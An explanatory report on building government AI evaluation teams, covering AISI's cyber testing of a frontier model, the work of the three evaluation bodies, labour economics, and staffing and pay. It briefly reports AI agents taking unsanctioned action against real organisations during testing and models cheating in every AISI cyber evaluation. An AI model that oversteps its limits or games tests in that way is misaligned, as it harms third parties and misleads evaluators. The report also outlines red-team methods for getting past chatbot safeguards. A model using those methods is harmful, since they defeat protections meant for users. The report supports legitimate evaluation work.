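# Building a workforce of AI safety evaluators inside government

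## What government AI evaluators do and who employs them

A government AI evaluator is a public employee who designs, runs or interprets tests of what AI models can do and whether their built-in safeguards work. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which are developed by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An evaluator might test whether a model could attack a company's network, or whether a persistent user can get past its refusal to discuss weapons.

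Britain opened the first government institute for AI safety evaluation in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries. The best known employers are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISSI, called CAISI until 2026) and the European Commission's AI Office. All of them need people whom the AI companies also want and can pay far more. A government that hires from those companies, or loses staff to them, also has to ask whether its evaluators can judge the industry fairly.

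### One evaluation, step by step

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April but kept from general release because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. AISI's published account, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, covers nearly every part of an evaluator's job.

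Evaluators start by choosing a risk to test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists research areas including the misuse of models for cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards, AI's influence on people's opinions, and models' ability to copy themselves or do AI research without human help. For Mythos Preview, the risk was hacking, which AISI had tracked since 2023.

Next, evaluators need a test. AISI used "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, but a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. For a related set of shorter tasks, the AI Security Institute's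 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that evaluators timed human experts on just over a third and asked specialists to estimate the rest. By May 2026 the best models were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in that set, so it was close to useless for comparing them.

Evaluators also need access to the model. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) access before any public release, and AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get it, according to a New York Times article republished by The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Evaluators often want a version with some protections turned off, because they are measuring what malicious users could do with it. This makes the testing itself hazardous. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that during a routine cyber test,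 with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Evaluation teams therefore need staff who can build test environments that contain the agents.

Once evaluators have access to a model, they try to draw out its best performance, which specialists call elicitation. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it too little time or poor tools. AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on each of ten attempts at the simulated network. Scores were still rising at that limit, so the published result is a lower bound on the model's ability. Testing safeguards requires a different kind of elicitation, in which a "red team" plays the attacker,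 rephrasing forbidden requests and sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it complies. The Star reports that AISI's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

Grading is simple when a test has a flag to find. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It finished a 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Grading is harder when models cheat. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A correct answer may therefore not show the skill the test was meant to measure, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out.

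The evaluators then have to interpret the scores. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but declined to say how it would fare against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial equipment. AISI did not treat this as proof that the model was weak against such equipment, because it had stalled in the ordinary office-network sections. This caution was sensible, because in May a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

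The evaluators' last step is to report their results. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, with advice to organisations on security updates, access controls and logging. But according to the Star, AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and the red team reports the vulnerabilities it finds to the developer, which tries to fix them.

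### The skills, and which of them are scarce

Evaluation takes people with different skills. Machine learning engineers run the models at scale, write the software that lets a model use tools, and secure the test environment. Specialists in subjects such as computer security or biology know what a dangerous result would look like. People with a background in experimental psychology or political science are useful for studies of persuasion.

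Statisticians are important because the samples are small. Three successes in ten attempts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI's estimate of how fast cyber ability is growing also rests on limited data, since only six tasks in the set take a human eight hours or more. In February 2026 it calculated that the length of task that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. To check whether any one model was driving that figure, its staff removed each in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Evaluators also need the skill to explain both the trend and its weakness in a page of plain English for a minister who is deciding whether to warn hospitals.

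Experts in security, biology and statistics can be found outside the AI industry, in universities, intelligence services and consultancies. The ability to get the most out of a frontier model is probably the scarcest skill, since people learn it by working with such models daily, and the companies have the models. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train these models, so AISI has to recruit people who already have that knowledge. In mid-2026, AISI's chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. People who combine several of these skills are rarer still. No standard degree course produces microbiologists who can also tell a model's real failure from a badly built test. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) describes Europe's pool of independent evaluators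 qualified to assess frontier models as thin, even compared with the AI Office's own small unit.

### Three employers with different powers

**AISI.** Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute as the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It took its present name in February 2025. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no rule requires anyone to report a refusal, so Parliament might not hear of one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe AISI's access as resting on goodwill. The White House interrupted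 that access for 17 days in autumn 2026. The law may change. In October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn from AI security incidents, while Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) interprets it as giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. A month later the committee still listed the lack of statutory access as a gap in British law.

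**CAISSI.** The US centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, and renegotiated the agreements. By May 2026 the centre had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies take part voluntarily. The centre's two roles are in some tension. It leads evaluations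 of national security risks, but it is also industry's main point of contact in government and is charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Other US agencies now also have a role in evaluating AI. Under the June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished the detailed framework in August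 but did not publish it.

The European Commission created the AI Office in early 2024 to supervise general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has had powers that AISI and CAISI lack, which Christoph lists from least to most severe. The office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access can itself lead to a fine, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, which adds that the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

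Of the three, only the AI Office can compel and fine companies, so it faces different threats to its independence. An evaluator is independent if it can choose its tests, reach its findings and publish them without control by companies or politicians. AISI and CAISSI work by invitation. A company that dislikes their findings can stop sending models, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the firms they test, whatever their staff's backgrounds. The AI Office does not depend on their goodwill. Its main risk is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, through long dialogue with them or through staff who hope to work for them. A rule on staff conflicts of interest would therefore address the main danger in Brussels but only part of the danger in London and Washington.

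### Whether the state needs its own evaluators

AI companies test their own models, as do non-profit groups and private firms. Sunak told the New York Times that the companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", and the same objection applies in part to outside testers whom the developer chooses and pays. A government team can also work with secret intelligence about who might misuse a model, which few private testers could see. The Commons committee adds a constitutional reason, that decisions about how much risk society should accept belong to a government that answers to Parliament, and that a government without technical skill of its own has to rely on others for the facts.

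There is nonetheless a serious case for hiring outside evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, fund them from a voluntary fee on companies, and assign them to audits so that no developer picked its own examiner. The paper overstates the problem when it claims that safety assurances rest entirely on tests by the companies or testers they select, since CAISSI has carried out 40 evaluations, but the proposal does not depend on that claim. It also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence, and that private auditors, being further from the White House, might be freer than civil servants. A companion proposal, the Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the National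 Security Agency both sets the threshold for powerful models and judges which models meet it. It would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and technical staff and take no money from the developers.

Outside groups can also measure what AI models can do. METR, a research non-profit, found that the length of software tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's figure for cyber tasks. A minister can be more confident when two teams reach similar numbers by separate routes, which is a reason to pay for both. AISI already collaborates with some outside groups, such as the security firm Irregular, with which it studied how much computing a fair test needs.

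Contracting does not increase the supply of evaluators, though, because auditors and research centres would recruit from the same small pool as the state. Somebody in government would still have to specify the tests, notice when a contractor had set the token limit too low, and explain the result to ministers. A state can hardly manage without any evaluators of its own, so the choice is how many to employ.

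It is harder to study how to recruit and keep evaluators. AISI, the oldest of the three bodies, turned three in November 2026. Nobody has spent a full career testing AI models for a government, and there are no records of how many evaluators stay for ten years, or of how those who came from a company behave when its next model arrives for testing. Older professions have such records. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, has trained disease investigators in a two-year programme since 1951, long enough to follow its graduates into retirement.

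## Economic theory of training, leaving and industry influence

Economists have developed theories about who pays for training when trained staff can leave, and about how officials behave when the firms they oversee might hire them later. None of this work was done with AI evaluators in mind. A theoretical model shows only what follows from its assumptions, so its usefulness here depends on how closely those assumptions match the evaluators' situation.

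### Who pays for training

Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) distinguishes general training, which makes a worker more productive at many employers, from specific training, which raises productivity more at the employer that provides it than anywhere else. A doctor's training at one hospital is general because the doctor can use it at another, while learning how one organisation runs is specific training.

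Becker then asked what a profit-seeking employer would do if it had to compete for staff. Call MP the value of the work that a newcomer could do now if she spent no time learning, and W her wage during training. C is the cost of training her, which includes the output she loses while learning as well as the money spent on teaching. G is the employer's later gain: the value of her future work minus her future wages, discounted to the present. Competition pushes employers to the point where what they receive equals what they pay:

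MP + G = W + C

If training is completely general, other employers will pay the trainee what she is worth once it ends, and her own employer must match them or lose her. The employer therefore gains nothing from the training (G = 0), and her wage during training is her marginal product minus the cost of training (W = MP − C). She pays for the training through this lower wage and later collects the whole benefit as higher pay. If training is completely specific, other employers have no reason to pay more for it, so her employer can keep some of the gain and is willing to bear some of the cost.

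Becker's model of training is awkward for a government to follow. Take, for illustration, a recruit who could do £60,000 of work in her first year and whose training costs £20,000. In the model, her employer would pay her £40,000 that year and, if she could then do £90,000 of work a year for any employer, £90,000 a year afterwards. A public body with a fixed pay scale might pay her £60,000 in the first year and £65,000 in the second. It would then have spent £20,000 on her training and be offering her £25,000 a year less than its rivals.

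Becker thought that an employer who paid for training but did not pay market wages to the people it had trained would attract too many trainees and keep too few trained people. His example was the US military, which paid for much of its recruits' training. Re-enlistment was lowest among people whose military skills had the most civilian use, and well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. Becker added that the military, which is not judged by its profits, had no trouble surviving. A state can choose to train workers for an industry, provided that it does so knowingly and keeps enough instructors.

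### Which evaluator skills belong to government

Most of what an evaluator learns is general training in Becker's sense, meaning that it is useful to other employers. AI companies, private auditors and non-profit testers would all pay for someone who can draw out a model's best performance, build a secure test environment or judge how much can be concluded from ten attempts. AI companies test their own frontier models. If only governments did so, some of these skills might be specific to government, much as flying a fighter jet is of little use to an airline. Becker noted that whether training is specific also depends on the labour market. An employer with no competitors for its staff could treat nearly all training as specific, while one that faces constant raiding can make far fewer specific investments.

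A smaller set of skills is worth more inside government than outside it. Evaluators learn how to turn secret intelligence about attackers into a test, which officials need to hear a warning and how to word it, and the quirks of the agency's own test suites and past results. Becker also counted hiring costs, such as interviews, tests and reference checks, as specific investments, because the employer loses their value when the employee leaves. Security vetting is an expensive example. Knowledge of how the regulator works is harder to classify because, although it looks specific, a company facing an inquiry from the European Commission's AI Office would pay well for someone who used to run those inquiries.

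Becker advises employers and workers to share both the cost of training in specific skills and the return on it. An employer that pays for all of the training loses its money when the worker quits, so it should pay her somewhat more than she could earn elsewhere. This is hard to do for evaluators because their general skills have already raised their outside pay, perhaps far beyond any public pay scale.

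Employers pay for general training more often than this theory predicts. Acemoglu and Pischke explain why in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*. If frictions in the labour market compress wages, so that training raises a worker's pay by less than it raises her output, her employer keeps the difference and has a reason to train her. Kessler and Lülfesmann (2002) find in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* that an employer able to offer specific training will invest in general training too. Both arguments give a government some hope, since an evaluator who is unusually useful in her present post is worth training further. But the first argument depends on weak competition for skilled workers, and AI companies compete hard for them.

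The theory is also less relevant to experienced recruits. When AISI hires someone who has led a team at an AI company, it does not have to teach her how frontier models behave. It pays for recruitment, vetting and some months of settling in, and it recovers those costs only if she stays.

### The arithmetic of turnover

The shorter the average stay, the more evaluators a body must recruit each year to maintain its headcount. When arrivals match departures, headcount equals the number of recruits a year multiplied by their average stay in years. A body with 100 evaluators therefore needs 50 recruits a year if they stay two years on average, and 20 if they stay five.

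Newcomers also take time to become useful. Suppose each needs six months, during which an experienced colleague spends a quarter of her time supervising that newcomer. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has published measured values for AI evaluators.

| Average stay | Recruits needed a year | Staff still learning | Fully useful staff | Left after supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 | 25 | 75 | 68.8 |
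| 3 years | 33.3 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 |
| 5 years | 20 | 10 | 90 | 87.5 |

Staff who stay two years are productive for 75% of their paid time, compared with 90% for those who stay five. Supervision widens the gap, because shorter stays mean more newcomers and fewer people to teach them. With supervision included, a body with two-year stays would need about 127 staff to do the work that one with five-year stays does with 100. Extending stays from two years to three recovers more productive time than extending them from three to five.

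The result is sensitive to how long evaluators take to learn the job. If they take a full year to become useful, the two-year body gets the work of 37.5 evaluators for 100 salaries, and the five-year body gets 75, twice as much. A recruit from an AI company who already knows how to test models may need only weeks to learn the job, which makes a two-year stay look much better.

Average tenure can be a misleading guide to how experienced a workforce is. If a body hires 20 people a year, and half leave after one year while the other half stay for nine, the average stay is five years and the headcount settles at 100, but 90 of those 100 are long-stayers. A programme can therefore lose half of every intake after a year and still have an experienced workforce, though it helps a great deal if the people who stay are good.

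### Who leaves first

In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, Bond and Glode (2014) model who stays in regulation. Workers are either high-skilled or low-skilled and can become bankers or financial regulators. The key assumption is that regulators get a benefit besides pay, such as a sense of public service, and that this benefit exceeds what a banker could expect to gain from misconduct.

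In a worked example, a high-skilled worker succeeds at two-thirds of tasks and a low-skilled worker at one-third, in either job. A success is worth 300 to a bank, so banks pay the two workers 200 and 100. Each worker values regulatory work at 50 more than banking, so the regulator can hire them for 150 and 50. The high-skilled worker is twice as productive but costs the regulator three times as much. An agency that wants the most findings for its money therefore hires high-skilled workers only when it has run out of low-skilled ones. With a bigger budget, it can hire more regulators, but bankers remain more skilled on average.

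In the same example, suppose that a boom doubles the value of a banking success to 600 while the benefit of public service stays at 50. The low-skilled worker now earns 200 in banking and will not regulate for less than 150, three times the previous wage. An agency with a budget of 1,500 can then hire ten such regulators instead of 30. The agency loses any high-skilled regulators first, and Bond and Glode find that misconduct rises.

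Public-service motivation is still worth having, because without it the agency would have to pay everyone more. Bond and Glode also sketch how it could draw people from industry into government, since someone already rich from working in industry gives up less by taking a public salary. That may describe some of the senior researchers who have moved from AI companies to AISI.

Bond and Glode's model assumes that two low-skilled regulators can do the work of one high-skilled regulator, which is its weak point when applied to AI. The assumption may be tolerable for routine inspection, but three mediocre testers who all fail to get past an AI model's safeguards cannot replace one who succeeds. Bond and Glode acknowledge that if workers of different skill cannot substitute for each other, the nature of the work fixes the mix of skills an agency needs. An evaluation body would then have to hire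 some high-skilled people at whatever pay the industry sets.

### Two accounts of the revolving door

Some evaluators will go to work for companies whose models they have tested. Scholars of regulation call movement between government and industry, in either direction, the revolving door, and they have two rival accounts of how it affects officials while they are still in office.

In the capture account, officials go easy on firms that might hire them. Brezis and Weiss (1997) call a later job an implicit bribe if it pays more than the official could otherwise get. The firm will offer it when lax regulation is worth more than the job costs. By their reasoning, a higher public salary doesn't help because the official receives it whether she is strict or lenient.

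A firm and an official cannot sign a contract that trades leniency for a later job, so the firm needs some other reason to keep its promise once she has helped it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that firms keep such promises because later officials can see whom they hire. In their model, a firm wants permission to make a product that may be unsafe. An expert at the regulator sometimes finds proof of danger, which she can hide but cannot fake. If she hides it, the regulator sees only that she found nothing, and approves the product. When the firm later hires a lenient expert, her successors learn that leniency is rewarded. They would not learn this from a secret bribe. The argument depends on the firm meeting the regulator repeatedly and caring about future cases. If they meet only once, or the firm is impatient, the promise is not credible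 and the government can let its experts take jobs in the industry.

An AI evaluator who hid evidence would be hard to detect, because a low score can reflect a poor test rather than a weak model.

In the rival account, skill-signalling, the prospect of an industry job makes officials more demanding. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gives two reasons. An official who wants a job in the industry will learn more about it, which also makes her a better regulator. She may also regulate more aggressively to show the firm how able she is. Both effects require that firms want to hire people with the same abilities that make a good regulator. Che also finds a possible benefit in collusion. An official who hopes to be paid for her silence must first find something the firm wants hidden, so she monitors harder. Some of these deals fall through, and the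 government then learns things it would otherwise have missed.

*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) takes a favourable view of the revolving door in public utility regulation, where a firm may hesitate to invest because it cannot be sure how the regulator will treat it afterwards. If managers and regulators all leave at the same time, neither side can later reward the other's good behaviour, so the firm has little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and a revolving door give people a stake in what happens after their present job, so cooperation can last, provided each side responds to what the other did before. For a body like AISI, the equivalent of a utility's investment is a developer's decision to hand over an unreleased model. Continuity of staff and some movement between the two sides might well make developers more willing to do that. Unlike investment by a utility, though,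 some forms of cooperation between evaluators and developers would be against the public's wishes, such as cooperating over what to leave out of a report.

In Bond and Glode's second model, which has two periods, young regulators gain skills in office, and those who become highly skilled move to banking in mid-career. The prospect of that move makes young people willing to regulate for less pay, so an open door makes them cheaper to hire. The high-skilled young still go straight into banking, so the model doesn't support the claim, often made by defenders of an open door, that it attracts better recruits. Closing the door would raise the cost of recruits and might leave the agency less productive.

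### What would tell the accounts apart

Under the capture account, officials who later join the industry should have been softer in office than colleagues who stayed, especially towards the firm that hired them, whereas under the skill-signalling account they should have been tougher.

Firms like to hire able people, and able people find more problems, so officials who leave for industry could have tougher records even if none of them changed their behaviour to win a job. Better evidence comes from what officials do when their job prospects worsen, for example because an industry stops hiring or a new law restricts later employment. Under capture they should become stricter, and under skill-signalling they should relax. Toughness can also be self-serving, since an official who plans to sell advice on complying with the rules gains from making them complicated.

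Researchers have run such tests on patent examiners, financial regulators and others, with mixed results. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) advises policymakers against any single rule and suggests that limits on later jobs should depend on the agency and the role the official takes up.

### How the AI industry differs

Very few companies develop frontier models, and they submit one model after another for testing. This is close to the setting in which De Chiara and Schwarz find that an unspoken promise of a job becomes credible if the developers are patient. Even a few companies offer some protection if they compete for staff, because an evaluator whom one company resents can go to another. That protection would vanish if all of them preferred lenient people.

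The bribe, in Brezis and Weiss's sense, is the extra pay that a lenient evaluator would get from an AI company over a strict one. The overall gap between public and private salaries is very large, but it does not measure this bribe. If an able evaluator could get the same high salary however strict she had been, the salary gives her no reason to be lenient. A large overall gap does make staff leave, which is a serious problem, but a government could have that problem without any capture.

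High industry pay makes some remedies expensive. De Chiara and Schwarz consider paying experts a bonus for reporting danger, which has to outweigh whatever the firm might offer for silence. A rich and patient firm could push the bonus beyond what a government can afford. They usually prefer a conditional ban, under which an expert who reports evidence against a firm may join it and an expert who reports none may not. This keeps some of the benefits of letting experts move to industry. But it would be hard to apply to evaluators, because an honest tester who found nothing wrong with a harmless model would lose a career option. The theory also assumes that experts cannot invent evidence, but an evaluator chooses how many attempts to run and how to describe the outcome, so the ban might tempt her to exaggerate.

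AI companies can also withhold their models from AISI and its American counterpart, which test only by invitation. The ambitious official Che describes can be aggressive because the firm cannot refuse to be regulated. But if an evaluator offends a company, her whole institute could lose access to its models, so her managers have a reason to restrain her even if she never intends to leave.

The prospect of a job at an AI company probably affects an evaluator differently depending on the task. A company generally wants to hear privately about holes in its safeguards before attackers find them, so an evaluator who hopes to work there can impress it by breaking through quickly and explaining precisely how she did it, which is the behaviour Che describes. The company may be much less pleased if she says publicly that its new model is dangerous, or advises ministers that it should delay a release.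 Ambitious evaluators might therefore search hard for flaws but be more lenient when deciding what to publish. To check this, an outsider would need to compare the private findings with the published report.

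## Staffing records of the AI evaluation bodies

Whether a government gets back what it spends on evaluators depends largely on how many it has, how much less it pays them than AI companies would, and how long they stay. Public information is fair on headcount and good on AISI's pay, but there is almost none on how long evaluators stay.

### How many evaluators there are

In August 2025 AISI employed about 250 people, including about 90 technical staff (the researchers and engineers who do the evaluation work), according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Nine months later the New York Times article in The Star gave the institute "roughly 100 employees". That figure probably leaves out people who work on policy and operations, and AISI almost certainly had not lost more than half its staff. In July 2026 DSIT (2026), Britain's Department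 for Science, Innovation and Technology, reported in its annual accounts that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff, which matches the newspaper's figure. The latest public total appears to be the 250 from August 2025.

The AI Office's staff totals include many people who do not test models. The office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of that year, which would have made 160. By mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She was answering a question about whether the EU had the capacity to enforce its rules, so she would presumably have given a higher number if she had one. More than 40 of those people worked in the AI safety unit, and most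 of them had technical backgrounds.

The AI Office's safety unit and its regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people when the office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The Commission expects to add about 40 during 2027. The European Commission's call for applicants, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), lists these posts as being for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, without giving a number for each. All of them depend on the 2027 budget. If the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued at the end of 2024 that they needed at least 200.

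NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams, five of them technical, in Washington and San Francisco, but gives no headcount. The Associated Press called the centre "tiny" in a November 2026 report published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

| Body | Date | All staff | Staff closest to evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | August 2025 | about 250 | about 90 technical | Transformer |
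| AISI | July 2026 | no figure | over 100 technical | DSIT |
| AI Office | autumn 2025 | over 125 | no figure | Transformer |
| AI Office | mid-2026 | over 140 | over 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| AI Office | August 2026 | no figure | 71 in two units, including lawyers | Politis |
| CAISSI | November 2026 | no figure | no figure | – |

### Budgets

AISI started with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million, according to Center for Future Generations figures that Transformer cites. The Star reports £360 million in government backing for AISI but does not state how many years that covers. The Associated Press reports that the US centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million, or £60 million, a year for AISI. At that rate £360 million would last six years, so it is presumably a multi-year sum.

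The New York Times also put the US centre's 2026 funding at about $10 million, matching another press report. The two reports are weaker evidence than the text of the appropriation, since both reporters may have taken the number from the same source. The figure may leave out staff whom NIST pays from other funds. If it is right, it limits the centre's size. At an illustrative $250,000 a year per engineer, including benefits, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. By NIST's count, President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned the centre seventeen tasks.

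### Pay and contract terms

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes its pay scale in its job adverts. The scale in *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, advertised in August 2026, divides each salary into a base in line with civil service pay and a "technical allowance". The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base.

| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
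|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

The allowance lets AISI pay nearly double the base rate at the top without changing the civil service scale, but the maximum salary has not changed. A 2025 advert, preserved on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, also offered £145,000 at Level 7, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. By August 2026 the base had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount, so a Level 7 researcher gained a slightly larger pension contribution but no extra salary.

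The evidence on company pay is much weaker. Transformer reported that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn packages worth seven figures, and in a few cases hundreds of millions of dollars. The Star reported that many AISI staff had turned down multimillion-dollar offers. These are journalists' statements, not backed by payroll records or company filings, and declined offers are hard to check. An evaluator on £145,000 (about $195,000) earns about a fifth of even the lowest seven-figure package.

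Shares can greatly widen the gap. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded AISI and chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026.

AISI could not match such pay, but it could afford to narrow the gap. A hundred people at the Level 7 rate would cost about £16.7 million a year with pensions, a little over a quarter of the annual budget estimated above. A hundred people at $1 million each would cost more than the whole budget. The £145,000 ceiling therefore probably reflects what a government is willing to pay a civil servant more than a shortage of money, and AISI could raise it for a few people with the rarest skills.

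The AI Office pays less. Its 2025 job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer, though EU staff pay very little tax on their salaries. The technology specialists it wants for 2027 will be contract agents in function group IV. Their first contracts will last one year and can be extended to six years in total, after which even those who do well must leave or win a different kind of job.

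CAISI has no public pay scale like AISI's. When its Frontier Assessment team advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff", NIST placed the job in its pay bands ZP-IV and ZP-V. ZP-IV requires a year's experience equivalent to grade 12 on the ordinary federal scale, and ZP-V requires a year equivalent to grade 14. NIST can extend the appointment for up to four years without a new competition. The first year may be a trial, after which the job ends unless the employee receives written certification that keeping her serves the public interest. To guard against conflicts of interest, which would matter for anyone arriving with company shares, new staff must also disclose their finances within 30 days and every year afterwards.

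### Hiring without open competition: AISI's Class Approvals

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition, a rule enforced by the Civil Service Commission. AISI went to the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the two bodies worked out an arrangement called a Class Approval.

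The legal basis is section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, which allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's parent department, DSIT, had to make a business case, and argued that the institute had an urgent goal and needed skills that did not exist elsewhere in government.

A Class Approval exempts a whole category of appointments from open competition, rather than a single appointment as an ordinary exemption does. AISI could therefore hire a small number of people without seeking approval for each one, provided that it kept to set limits on the type of role and followed a specified recruitment process, including technical and behavioural interviews. The interviews were meant to guard against managers hiring their friends, as an open competition would have done.

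The Commission then used regular reports and meetings to monitor whether AISI kept to the conditions. As it gained confidence, it expanded the pilot and allowed DSIT more exemptions. The Commission's chief executive, Kate Owen, described this as applying the rules with judgement and without lowering standards.

The exemptions give access to specialists "for a fixed period", but the Commission does not state how long. It publishes every exemption at Pay Band 2 and above to guard against abuse. That band is for senior management, so the published list would probably omit most evaluators, whose base pay is at most £74,605.

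The Commission has since extended Class Approvals to other organisations and calls the pilot a success. It has not said how many evaluators AISI hired this way, how long each hire took, or how the recruits performed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI "effectively funneled top technical talent" into government despite its lower salaries, but the evidence they link to is the Commission's own account.

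AISI also advertises jobs openly, and hiring for those involves more steps. Applicants for the programme manager post submitted a CV and a short note, then had a screening interview, a take-home exercise, a technical interview, a behavioural interview and a conversation with senior leaders.

### Hiring in Brussels and Washington

Recruitment at the AI Office takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and is a donor to Transformer's publisher, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Senior posts took longer. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. By August 2026, Politis had reported that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had become chief scientific adviser, which appears to be the same job.

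The steps in the 2026 call for contract agents help explain why hiring takes time. Candidates had to register in the database of the EU's personnel selection office and complete a separate form by 8 September. They also need a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. When a vacancy arises, the Commission searches the forms for suitable candidates and may invite some to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. It does not have to hire those who pass. A multiple-choice test is cheap and hard to rig, but it is a poor way to find someone who can get past a model's safeguards.

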